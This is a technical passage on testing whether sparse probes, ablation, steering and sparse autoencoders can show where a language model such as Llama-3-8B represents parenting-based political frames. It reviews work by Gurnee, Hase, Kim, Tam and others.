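In Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, sparse probes failed most clearly at detecting falsehood, which is perhaps closer to a socio-political frame than a part of speech is. The probes did poorly at distinguishing true from false completions of factual statements when they used few neurons. Accuracy rose as they used more, reaching 90 percent in the best layer at about 1,024 neurons. Gurnee and colleagues think that even this probe detected a pattern of confusion after an unexpected completion, rather than falsehood. Their filter kept only 1,024 neurons per layer, so accuracy might have kept rising with more.

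F1 and accuracy are poor measures once a probe is nearly perfect, because extra neurons can make its answers more confident without changing them. For compound words, Gurnee and colleagues therefore also plotted the logistic loss, which penalises unconfident answers. The loss fell steadily as the probes used more neurons, then abruptly stopped falling. They suggest that the number of neurons at that point may indicate how many the model uses for the feature.

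Asghari and Nenno report only two points on each curve, for one dimension (k = 1) and for five (k = 5). These scores could fit a localised feature, the mixed case in the table, or a distributed feature with shared noise. Telling the three apart would require scores at more values of k and from a dense probe.

### The same probe after a random rotation

If the model's own axes matter, a sparse probe should do worse when the recorded hidden states are randomly rotated. The researcher multiplies every hidden state by the same rotation matrix, selects dimensions from scratch, and repeats this for many rotations. A dense probe with the usual squared penalty gives the same results before and after rotation, so it can be used to check the code.

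Gurnee and colleagues ran a version of this test on compound words. They took the 100 neurons with the largest mean differences in a layer, trained a one-neuron probe on each, and kept the 50 best scores. They then repeated this with random mixtures of all the neurons in the layer, averaging over five sets of mixtures. The real neurons predicted the compound words better, so the neuron axes carry some meaning. Gurnee and colleagues think the test understated this advantage because the task was easy, which helped the random mixtures. The probes only had to distinguish a compound such as "social security" from phrases that share one of its words, and other differences in context may have helped.

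They saw no reason to expect native axes to have such an advantage in the residual stream, apart from side effects of the optimiser. De Varda and colleagues later found some advantage for native axes, but it would add only two or three percentage points of accuracy to a probe like the one on dimension 133. Detecting a three-point difference at an accuracy of 81 percent would take roughly 700 test texts.

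A large drop after rotation would be strong evidence that the difference between the classes lies close to an axis. But a dimension that responds to "father" would produce the same drop, so the drop wouldn't show that the difference is the frame. The absence of a drop is also ambiguous, because random directions do better when a difference between the classes is large compared with the noise in most directions, as the last row of the table shows, and real texts can differ greatly in topic and style.

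### Deleting the dimension and probing again

Iterative pruning would remove dimension 133 from the probe's input and train a new probe on the other 4,095. The language model runs unchanged. If the new dense probe's accuracy falls to chance, no other dimension at that layer and token carries information that a linear probe can use. Among the calculated cases, this happens only in the first row.

Repeating the deletion gives more detail. If 100 dimensions share the difference equally, the best remaining dimension scores 58 percent in every round until all 100 are gone. If ten dimensions each carry a copy of it, the best remaining one scores 98 percent for ten rounds and then 50. In the mixed case, the best single dimension drops from 92 to 56 percent after the first deletion while a dense probe stays at 92, so the researcher should record both scores.

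Deleting a dimension and training a new probe can easily make a localised frame look distributed. Suppose dimension 133 carries the whole frame. After it is deleted, a new probe can still detect the word "father", the topic of families or GPT-4's style, so it will do well on Asghari and Nenno's texts. A high score after deletion would be much better evidence that other dimensions carry the frame if the texts were matched pairs, which minimise such differences.

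### Choosing again on other texts

If dimension 133 is special, the selection should also find it on other texts. A researcher can repeatedly split the texts into random halves, select a dimension on each half, and count how often the two match. Two dimensions picked at random from 4,096 would almost never match.

If dimension 133 separates the classes as well as its test score suggests, and the other dimensions are pure noise, a rough calculation suggests it would have the largest standardised mean difference in about 95 percent of halves with 19 or 20 texts per class. If it came first much less often, some other dimensions must also separate the classes, or its true accuracy must be lower than its test score suggests.

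Drawing new samples from the same 78 texts with replacement is a weaker test than splitting them into separate halves. Each sample contains about 63 percent of the original texts, so a dimension that separated the full set by luck will often do so again. Separate halves avoid this overlap, but any difference that runs through the whole dataset, such as authorship, will still favour the same dimension in both.

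Comparing rankings from completely different texts is a better test still. Antverg and Belinkov compared the 100 top-ranked dimensions for the same grammatical attribute in different languages. When they ranked the 768 dimensions in a middle layer of multilingual BERT by mean difference, Spanish and French shared 70 of the top 100 for grammatical number, compared with 13 expected by chance. However, the rankings from their bell-curve method rarely agreed across languages. Disagreement can therefore come from the selection method and doesn't prove that the feature is distributed.

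### Shuffled labels and control tasks

A search through thousands of dimensions will always find something, so the researcher needs to know how well it scores when there is no real signal. The simplest control is to shuffle the labels at random and repeat the entire procedure, including the selection. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) did this ten times for each task and used the average score as a baseline. Judging a single result takes more repetitions. With no real signal, the unshuffled score would still have a 1 in 11 chance of beating all ten shuffled scores, but only a 1 in 100 chance of beating 99.

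Held-out scores on shuffled labels should average about 50 percent. If they are clearly higher, information from the test texts has probably leaked into the selection. This would directly check whether Asghari and Nenno set their test texts aside early enough.

Plain shuffling doesn't detect a probe that has learned to recognise individual inputs. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, designed a control for this. Their probes predicted the part of speech of each word from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might always count as an adverb, for instance. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can only learn them word by word. Hewitt and Liang call the real accuracy minus the control accuracy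 the probe's selectivity:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are almost equally accurate, but the neural network could have reached its score largely by memorising words. Accuracy and selectivity also rank ELMo's first and second layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's small lead in accuracy may therefore only mean that its hidden states make individual words easier to recognise.

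This control doesn't transfer directly to stories, because each story occurs only once, so memorising it doesn't help with the test texts. Authors and genres do recur. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the idea to such a known confound. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will recover the right answer. Success is more common for states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which preserves whatever advantage position gives. All 50 of the main probes beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B. (The scores are the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly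 chosen failure, so guessing gets 0.5.)

For the frames, a researcher could shuffle the labels only among texts by the same author. A probe that detected only GPT-4's style would still score about 70 percent on the shuffled labels. Dimension 133's 81 percent would be 11 points higher, a difference of about two of the 16 test texts.

The researcher could also shuffle the labels separately within the texts that contain "father" and within those that don't. A search for the word would be just as accurate on the shuffled labels, so a probe would have to exceed that accuracy to show that it detects more than the word.

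When the labels have confounds, a probe can be highly selective without detecting the frame. For example, a probe that detects the word "father" would do very well on the real labels and no better than chance on fully shuffled ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, is too generous in such cases, because it treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property in question.

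Low selectivity is also hard to interpret. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74 percent on random word labels. By that measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but another test in the paper indicated the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels must come from the probe alone, since the hidden states may contain the information the control task needs.

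### Another genre or another author

A probe trained on GPT-4's stories should also work on Bible passages, newspaper columns and stories by people. If it does, GPT-4's style can't explain its success. But this test can't rule out a confound present in every genre. Strict father texts of any kind tend to mention fathers, for example, so the researcher also needs new texts that break this link, such as stories about a strict headmistress.

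A probe's failure on a new genre is harder to interpret than its success, because a dimension's average value can change with genre. For example, a dimension might average 1 for ordinary stories and 3 for strict father stories, but 4 for ordinary Bible passages and 6 for strict father ones. A probe with its threshold at 2 would then flag ordinary Bible passages too, even though the dimension still separates the two kinds by the same amount. So the researcher should also check whether frame texts rank above the others within each genre.

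Some evidence suggests that many dimensions change meaning between collections of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) measured how often common words occur in sentences with low to high values on each dimension of BERT's last hidden state. They used questions from Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of novels. Within any one collection, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily across five steps from low to high values for between 23 and 30 percent of word-dimension pairs, compared with 1.7 percent expected by chance. Only 1.9 percent of pairs did so in all four collections. That is still far more than chance would produce, so some dimensions have a stable relation to some words, but most of the patterns were specific to particular collections.

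### Activation over a broad corpus

The tests so far use texts selected for the frame. A researcher should also run the model on millions of ordinary texts and look at where the dimension has high values. This can reveal other things the dimension responds to, which a small set of controls is unlikely to include.

Gurnee and colleagues needed this step to interpret their results on compound words. For each of their 21 terms, they found many neurons that distinguished it almost perfectly from phrases sharing one of its words. On a broad corpus, the same neurons responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded both to "prime factors" and to the beginning of "International Covenant". Yet the summed activations of three such neurons separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination they observed. They believed this was the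 first demonstration of superposition among neurons in a real language model.

Gurnee and colleagues also found neurons that seemed to respond to only one thing, mostly in the middle layers. These "context neurons" indicate what kind of text the input is, such as French, Go code or US patent documents. A frame is similar because it belongs to a whole passage. But French is far more common in training data than Lakoff's strict father frame, so a dedicated neuron for the frame would improve the model's predictions less. Even the French neuron responds to French names in other languages. Gurnee and colleagues warn that it is extremely difficult to prove a neuron has only one meaning, because it may also respond to something very rare.

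Precision and recall are more useful here separately than combined in an F1 score. Suppose a threshold on dimension 133 flags 80 percent of strict father texts and 10 percent of all others. On balanced classes, its precision is 89 percent. If only one text in 1,000 in the broad corpus evokes the frame, precision falls to 0.8 percent, while recall stays at 80 percent. Reading a sample of the false positives would show whether they share a broader theme, such as authority, or have nothing in common.

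A neuron can have a high F1 for a feature even when most of its activations come from other text. One neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for the titles of scientific papers on Gurnee and colleagues' dataset, but those titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section titles, which were too rare among the randomly chosen negatives to affect the score.

Reading only the texts with the highest values can be misleading, as Bolukbasi and colleagues show with dimension 221 of BERT's last hidden state. In the Quora questions, the sentences with the highest values on this dimension were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were about events on particular dates, and in the novels, they were about people handling documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Anyone who had used only one collection would have reached a clear but wrong interpretation.

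Two annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing which sets had high values and which were drawn at random. Both found a pattern for 80 percent of the dimensions, 82 percent of random directions, and 14 percent of randomly drawn sets. On average, a dimension had 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Similar sentences have similar hidden states, so the sentences at the far end of almost any direction tend to resemble each other. A coherent list of top examples is therefore no evidence that a dimension is more meaningful than a random direction.

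Asghari and Nenno's texts with the highest values on dimension 133 would probably be about strict fathers, because half of the texts in that task are. A better sample would include texts from several collections and from the dimension's whole range of values.

### Superposition or composition

If a probe using five dimensions does much better than a probe using one, the frame could be in superposition, with several polysemantic dimensions representing it together. It could also be a composition of simpler features that each have their own dimension. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the curve of accuracy against k, the number of dimensions the probe uses, can look the same in both cases.

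A feature can be composed of others as a union or an intersection. A model might have no neuron for athletes but separate neurons for footballers, baseball players and so on. "Athlete" is then the union of these, and a probe needs all of them to find every athlete. Researchers can recognise a union because usually only one of the neurons responds to any given person. An example of an intersection would be a model that represents "living female footballer" through separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe would do poorly with one of these neurons and well with all three, but all three respond together to a living female footballer, as they would in superposition.

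A strict father frame could be an intersection of authority, punishment and family. Suppose each has its own noise-free dimension, every frame text contains all three, and the controls are split equally among the seven combinations that lack at least one. The authority dimension is high in every frame text and in three sevenths of the controls, so it classifies 79 percent of balanced texts correctly. Authority and punishment together classify 93 percent correctly, and all three classify 100 percent. Accuracy rises steeply as dimensions are added, and the score for authority alone is close to dimension 133's, but no single dimension represents the frame and nothing is in superposition.

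A researcher can distinguish composition from superposition by testing the dimensions on texts that each contain only one element of the frame. If the frame is a composition, one dimension should activate on a text about a sergeant giving orders, another on a text about a court fine, and the third on a text about a family picnic. If the frame is in superposition, all three should activate on strict father texts, but each should also respond to its own unrelated subjects in a broad corpus. A mixture is also possible, since the dimensions for authority or punishment may themselves be polysemantic.

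Even a perfect detector of authority, punishment and family might not detect the frame Lakoff describes. Matched pairs of texts in which both parents are strict and affectionate would test this, because both texts can include all three topics.

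## Intervention: whether the model uses what the probe finds

Dimension 133 could pass every test on recorded hidden states and still have no effect on what Llama-3-8B-Instruct writes. Those tests measure what a classifier can detect in the hidden states. To find out whether the model uses the same information, a researcher has to change the hidden state while the model is running and see whether the output changes.

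### Why a readable feature may go unused

The blocks above layer 17 read the hidden state h through weighted sums. A neuron with input weights v receives v·h, so moving h a distance α along a direction u changes the neuron's input by α(v·u). If v·u is zero for everything that reads the hidden state from there on, the move has only a small effect on the output, through the normalisation, which depends on the length of h. A probe could still read the direction perfectly, because its weights are fitted separately to the researcher's labels.

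For example, attention might copy a trace of the word "father" into dimension 133 of later tokens as a by-product of copying information that the model uses. A probe would find the trace even if no later layer used it.

### Ablation and steering

Ablation removes the variation in a feature. To ablate dimension j, the researcher sets it to its average value over ordinary texts, mⱼ, and leaves the other dimensions alone:

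hⱼ ← mⱼ

To ablate a direction u of length 1, where m is the average of u·h over ordinary texts, the formula is

h ← h − (u·h − m)u

Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

h ← h + αu

For a single dimension, this just adds α to hⱼ.

Replacing a residual-stream dimension with its average is better than setting it to zero. If a dimension is usually near 5 with a standard deviation of about 1, setting it to 0 moves it five standard deviations from its average. Any damage to the output may then come from the unusual value rather than the missing information.

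Later layers can also restore the ablated information. If a researcher ablates dimension 133 only at the last token in layer 17, attention in layer 18 can copy the same information from earlier tokens. A thorough ablation therefore covers every token and, ideally, every layer from 17 upwards.

### Removing single neurons

Gurnee and colleagues ablated the neuron that responds to French text by fixing its activation at zero for every token, then measured how much the model's next-token prediction loss rose. On French text, the loss rose by an average of 8 percent in the 70-million-parameter model and 0.2 percent in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The loss on other text hardly changed, so the neuron does something specific to French. Zero was probably a safe value to use here, because inactive neurons are close to zero anyway.

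The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons as the smaller one, and the effect was 40 times smaller. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the figures are consistent with the larger model spreading the computation across more neurons. An effect of 0.2 percent would be undetectable in a few dozen stories, so an experiment that ablates one dimension of an 8-billion-parameter model may need a much larger sample.

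Gurnee and colleagues showed the model a few worked examples and had it classify people by gender, by occupation and by whether they were alive. Removing individual neurons that sparse probes had linked to these facts made very little difference. The researchers offer two explanations. The neurons may be irrelevant, merely responding to a fact the model worked out earlier, or they may be redundant, with several carrying the same fact so that the rest are enough when one is missing.

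Removing neurons in groups can help distinguish redundant neurons from irrelevant ones. Suppose ten neurons carry copies of a fact and the model averages them. Removing one weakens the signal by a tenth, which may not change any answers, but removing all ten eliminates it. If the neurons are irrelevant, removing all ten has no more effect than removing ten random neurons. Measuring the probability of the right answer also helps, because that probability can fall long before the answer changes.

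### Whether an edit works where the information is

If changing the hidden state at layer 17 did change the frame of a story, it would be natural to conclude that the model keeps the frame there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this kind of inference on 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they ran causal tracing, the method that led Asghari and Nenno to layer 17. They also edited the weights of one feed-forward block to make the model give a false answer, such as placing the Autonomous University of Madrid in Sweden. They repeated the edit at different layers and scored each attempt:

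rewrite score = (p after − p before)/(1 − p before)

Here p is the probability of the false answer, so a perfect edit scores 1.

Edits generally did not score higher at layers where the trace was strong, though they should if facts are easiest to change where the model stores them. The correlation between trace strength and edit score was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual place for such edits, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variance in the scores, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent.

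Part of the reason may be that the edits nearly always worked. The average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried several editing methods and other tasks, including erasing and strengthening facts. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 percent of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. They suggest that information builds up gradually over many layers and that an edit at one layer can override what the others contribute. Tracing would then show where the model carries a fact, which need not be the best place to change it.

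*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) extends the argument from layers to attention heads and from facts to truthfulness. A common method, inference-time intervention, finds the heads whose outputs best predict whether a statement is true and adds a fixed vector to those outputs as the model generates text. With this method, intervening on the chosen heads appeared much more effective than intervening on random ones. But when the edits were optimised for each set of heads, editing 16 random heads was often just as effective as editing the chosen ones, and nearly as effective as retraining the whole model for truthfulness. Successful steering at one location is therefore weak evidence that the concept is located there, because edits almost anywhere may have the same effect.

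### Steering ideology through attention heads

The best-known study of political steering uses inference-time intervention. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, had three models (Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Vicuna-7B) begin a statement by each of 552 US politicians, nearly all of them members of the 2019–2021 Congress. They recorded the output of every attention head and trained a separate dense probe on each to predict the politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which is based on voting records and runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

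The best head in each model ranked held-out politicians with a rank correlation of 0.85 to 0.86, where 1 means the same order as the true scores and 0 means no relation. Shuffled scores gave about 0.15. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well as linear ones, so a direction seems to capture most of what the heads contain about ideology.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether the probes had only picked up facts about individual politicians. They had the models begin a statement by each of 400 news outlets and applied the probes without retraining them. The average prediction of the 32 best heads correlated at 0.72 to 0.80 with the outlets' slant, as rated by panels of one left-leaning, one centrist and one right-leaning analyst. This test is much harder than any applied to dimension 133, because news outlets have no congressional voting record.

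For the intervention, they changed the output x of each chosen head at every token the model generated:

x ← x + ασθ

Here θ is the list of weights from that head's probe, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations, and α sets the strength of the intervention. Positive values of α should make the text more conservative, and negative values more liberal. The researchers generated 1,134 essays on nine issues, using seven values of α and between 16 and 96 heads. GPT-4o rated the slant of each essay, after its ratings of a sample had agreed closely with those of ten people, some from each party and some from neither.

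Steering moved the essays in the intended direction in all three models. With 64 or more heads, the correlation between α and the rated slant was 0.61 for Llama-2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations shows that steering accounts for about 37 percent of the variation in slant in Llama-2 and about 15 percent in the other two. Steering worked best on immigration and abortion. Beyond a strength of 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

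The gradual response to α is good evidence that these directions can influence what the models write. It doesn't show that ideology is located in those particular heads, since the main text doesn't compare them with random heads, and the truthfulness result suggests that steering random heads might work as well. The study also provides little evidence about single dimensions. Each head of Llama-2-7B outputs 128 numbers, and the probe weights all of them, so steering 96 heads can change about 12,000 numbers per token.

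### What the ideology probes may be reading

Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the probing for the European Parliament of 1999 to 2004, using scores that place its 695 members from left to right by their votes. There was no intervention, so the study shows only what probes can read from the heads. It does include a revealing control. The model received the name of a US politician and the instruction to write it backwards, a task with nothing political about it. The table gives the rank correlation for the best head in each condition:

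| Prompt | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement by a US politician | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Statement by a member of the European Parliament | 0.42 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| US politician's name, to be written backwards | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The last row suggests that much of the signal comes from the name alone. Training on text about a well-known senator probably links the name to a party and a reputation, and a probe can pick up that link whatever the task is. The scores for European politicians are lower, perhaps because English text mentions them less often. Age doesn't seem to be the reason, because US politicians from the same years gave correlations of 0.80 to 0.87.

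The heads that best predict ideology are largely the same for both parliaments. Nourji compared the scores of all heads and found that the US and European results correlated with each other at 0.85 to 0.92, but with the backwards-name task at 0.48 to 0.62. So when asked for a political statement, the model seems to do more than recognize the name, and to do so in roughly the same heads for both continents.

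A direction that affects one political task may affect another less. In *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Zhang (2025) steered models along directions learned from DW-NOMINATE scores and tested them on three tasks: detecting political bias, simulating how people vote, and rewriting biased text neutrally. The directions carried over well to detecting bias but less well to simulating votes. Zhang concludes that models encode ideology in several partly separate structures. Steering also affected liberal and conservative outputs unequally.

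Zhang's master's thesis with the same main title, *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (2026), extends the method to images. It reports that steering the text part of an image-generating model changed the people and the style in its pictures. Aaron Schein, one of the three researchers behind the original study of politicians, supervised the thesis, so it is not fully independent confirmation.

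For frames, this suggests testing recognition and writing separately. If ablating dimension 133 lowered Llama-3-8B's ratings of strict father stories but did not change the stories it writes, the model would be using the dimension to recognise the frame but not to produce it.

### Steering partisanship along one direction

*The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026) is the study closest to the frame experiment in its choice of model and location. Tam used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the model that Asghari and Nenno probed. She trained dense probes on the last token's hidden state to predict the author's party, using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. Probes on the early layers did little better than chance. At layer 18, the probe ranked a random Republican tweet above a random Democratic one 93.5 percent of the time in cross-validation. Tam doesn't specify whether all of one member's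 tweets stayed on the same side of each split. If they didn't, the probe could have gained some accuracy by recognising individual writers.

The direction between the average Republican and average Democratic hidden states did much worse, at 71.5 percent. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies more than one dimension. Correlated noise could also produce it, since a probe can use uninformative dimensions to cancel noise in the others. Either way, the best direction for predicting party must weight many dimensions that comparing the averages would not identify.

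On 150 prompts, she then either ablated this direction or pushed the hidden state along it by 15 to 30 percent of the vector's length. When pushed left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with text about comprehensive insurance for every American. When pushed right, it produced "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the phrase to a real Republican congressman, apparently without basis. It also recommended living in Portland and Seattle when pushed left and in Oklahoma City and Omaha when pushed right, but its advice on cars hardly changed.

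These examples are striking, but Tam doesn't report how many of the 150 completions moved in the intended direction and seems not to have tried random directions of the same length. Two of the five political prompts shown in the paper gave results that fit poorly with the intended directions. Both pushes produced arguments against repealing Obamacare, and the push to the left produced an attack on enlarging the Supreme Court, which is mainly a Democratic proposal.

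Ablation was even less consistent. After it, the model's completion about Bernie Sanders was neutral, but the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "be a step back for patient care". The paper doesn't include the unmodified model's completions, so readers can't tell what ablation changed. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread through the model's weights, that one direction may not capture all of it, or that later layers may restore it.

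### Ideology and frames

None of these studies measured a frame, which is the way a text presents a situation. DW-NOMINATE describes how a person votes, and the labels in the tweet study record an author's party. A Republican senator's tweet about a football match may contain no frame of interest, and a story about a boy who loses his bicycle for a month can be a clear example of the strict father frame without any politics in it.

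The two should be related if Lakoff is right that conservatives reason from the strict father model. But the evidence for that theory is mixed, and a left–right direction probably also carries information about taxes, religion and the names of parties. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single political axis can confound separate concepts, and they study several dimensions of opinion instead.

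A researcher could easily check how much the directions overlap by learning a left–right direction from politicians in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and computing where Asghari and Nenno's stories fall along it. If the strict father stories scored no more conservative than the nurturing parent stories, success at steering ideology would provide little evidence about the frames.

Some of the steered completions come close to framing. Tam's model called Sanders "a champion of the working class" when steered one way and "the radical left" when steered the other. These are opposing moral judgements, and moral judgement is one of the four parts of a frame in Entman's definition. But nobody rated the completions for frames, so it's unclear whether steering consistently changes the frame or mostly changes whose side the text takes.

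### The missing experiment

Asghari and Nenno report no intervention on dimension 133 or 529. The experiment would need only the published model and a set of prompts that leave the frame open. Half could concern households ("Write a story about a girl who has lied to her parents") and half public policy. The steps are:

1. Generate a text for each prompt with the unmodified model.
2. Generate the texts again with dimension 133 at its average value for every token, first at layer 17 only and then at layer 17 and every layer above it.
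3. Raise dimension 133 by several different amounts, in the direction that the probe associates with the strict father frame, and lower it by the same amounts.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random dimensions that have about the same variance at layer 17.
5. Repeat them with a dense direction for the frame.
6. Do the same for dimension 529 and the nurturing parent frame.

The random dimensions need the same variance as dimension 133, because a dimension with large values can disrupt the model whatever it represents. Dimension 133 and each random dimension should also be scored at the sign and size of push that work best for it. These are the only choices when editing a single dimension, and the truthfulness study found that random heads did as well as the selected ones once each had its best edit. With 19 random dimensions, dimension 133 would rank first by chance one time in 20.

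Choosing the size of the push is difficult. If all 4,096 dimensions had the same spread and averaged about zero, a typical hidden state would be 64 standard deviations long. Tam's pushes of 15 to 30 percent of that length, if applied to a single dimension, would be 10 to 19 standard deviations, far more than ordinary text produces. A push within the normal range may be too weak to have a visible effect, and a stronger one may ruin the text. Testing several sizes, and pushing the same distances along the dense direction, would show whether a useful range exists in between.

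There are two natural choices for the dense direction: the difference between the average hidden states of matched strict father and other texts, and the weights of a dense probe. The probe may give large weights to dimensions that only help it cancel noise, and pushing those would change things that have nothing to do with the frame. It is therefore worth trying both. The comparison with dimension 133 is most informative for ablation:

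| Ablating dimension 133 | Ablating the dense direction | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Weakens the frame | Weakens it about as much | The model uses the frame mainly through dimension 133 |
| Does no more than a random dimension | Weakens the frame | The frame is distributed, or other dimensions carry copies |
| Does no more than a random dimension | Does no more than a random direction | The model doesn't use either one at layer 17, or later layers restore the information |
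| Removes fathers or punishment from the text, whatever the frame | Weakens the frame | Dimension 133 tracks a topic |

If the frame were spread equally across 100 dimensions, ablating one of them would remove only 1 percent of the squared distance between the classes, so the result in the second row is what we would expect from a distributed feature.

Raters should judge the texts without knowing which intervention, if any, produced them. They would give each text separate scores for the strict father frame, the nurturing parent frame, topic (whether it contains a parent, a child or a punishment) and fluency. Without the topic score, a dimension that only adds fathers to stories would look like a frame dimension, and without the fluency score, an intervention that garbles the text would seem to have removed the frame.

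Detecting a rise from 50 to 65 percent in the share of texts with the frame requires about 170 texts per condition, which adds up to more than 3,000 texts for the random dimensions at a single strength. People could rate a sample and a language model could rate the rest, as Kim and colleagues did for ideology. The researcher would first have to check that the rating model agrees with people about frames too, especially on stories in which a strict parent is also affectionate.

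## Sparse probes on features learned by sparse autoencoders

A probe on dimension 133 uses one number, while a probe along a dense direction uses 4,096. Sparse autoencoders offer an option in between. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary, from a language model's hidden states. A sparse probe can be built on a few of these learned features instead of the model's own dimensions.

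### How a sparse autoencoder works

The encoder turns a hidden state h into a list z of m numbers, where m is usually much larger than 4,096:

z = ReLU(Wh + c)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in z is the activation of one learned feature. The decoder then rebuilds the hidden state as a sum of directions, one per feature, each scaled by its activation:

ĥ = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

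Training adjusts W, c, b and the directions to minimise the average of this loss over a large number of hidden states:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the activations rather than on a probe's weights. Each direction has length 1, because otherwise the network could lower the penalty by halving every activation and doubling every direction.

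Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, that the penalty also shrinks activations that should be large. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by keeping a fixed number of the largest activations, such as 64, and setting the rest to zero. It can then minimise the reconstruction error alone, without the penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder learns a separate threshold for each feature.

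The earlier example of three features in two dimensions shows why this can undo superposition. Their directions are 120 degrees apart, so if only the first feature is present, with value 2, the readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are both present with value 2, the readings are 1, 1 and −2, and ReLU gives 1, 1 and 0, half the correct values. The method therefore works best when few features are present at once.

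### From a story to a frame classifier

To classify the story in which Leo loses his bicycle, a researcher takes the last token's hidden state at layer 17 and passes it through the autoencoder's encoder. With a TopK dictionary of 32,768 features, at most 64 of the resulting activations are non-zero. The researcher does this for every labelled text and trains a k-sparse probe on the activations, choosing the features by mean difference.

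Suppose that k = 2, and that one feature responds to punishments and the other to parents giving orders. For Leo's story, their activations are 2.0 and 1.5. If the fitted weights are 0.9 and 1.2 and the constant is −2, the probe computes 0.9 × 2.0 + 1.2 × 1.5 − 2 = 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83. If both features are inactive in the story where the mother helps him sweep up the glass, the probability is 0.12.

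The two kinds of sparsity are independent. The autoencoder describes each text with up to 64 features, while the probe may use only k of them.

### What "localised" means in a dictionary

A single learned feature can be spread over every raw dimension. In the earlier example of a 3-unit shift spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions, a probe on the best raw dimension classified 51 percent of the texts correctly. If the dictionary contains a feature along the direction of the shift, a probe on that one feature can reach 93 percent. The frame would then be localised in the dictionary even though it is distributed in the residual stream.

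Training sparse probes on autoencoder features avoids the problem that the model's axes may be arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream, and the encoder and decoder to match, doesn't change which features a text activates, so it no longer matters whether dimension 133 means anything by itself.

The dictionary may not contain the frame, because it is trained only to reconstruct hidden states. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) tested published dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 16, a dictionary of about 131,000 features left 32 percent of the variance unexplained, and one of about 33,000 left 37 percent. If the frame lies mostly in the unexplained part, a probe on learned features could miss it even though a probe on raw dimensions could find it.

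### Whether learned features make better probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as deciding whether a headline made the front page, whether a historical figure was a politician, and whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of their experiments used the last token at layer 20 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. They chose features by mean difference and usually gave the probe 16 or 128 of them.

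Their baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and small neural networks, all applied to the ordinary hidden state. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then added the feature probes to the list of methods and repeated the process. If learned features help, the second test score should be higher.

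With plenty of balanced data, the selection picked a feature probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected features to help more under harder conditions, so they varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024, made one class rare, or flipped up to half of the labels. Features gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions. Feature probes also generalised worse than logistic regression to altered test texts, such as translations. Experiments on Llama-3.1-8B gave similar results but did not include the altered texts. Asghari and Nenno's 62 training texts are well within the range of sample sizes tested, so there is little reason to expect autoencoder features to make a frame classifier more accurate.

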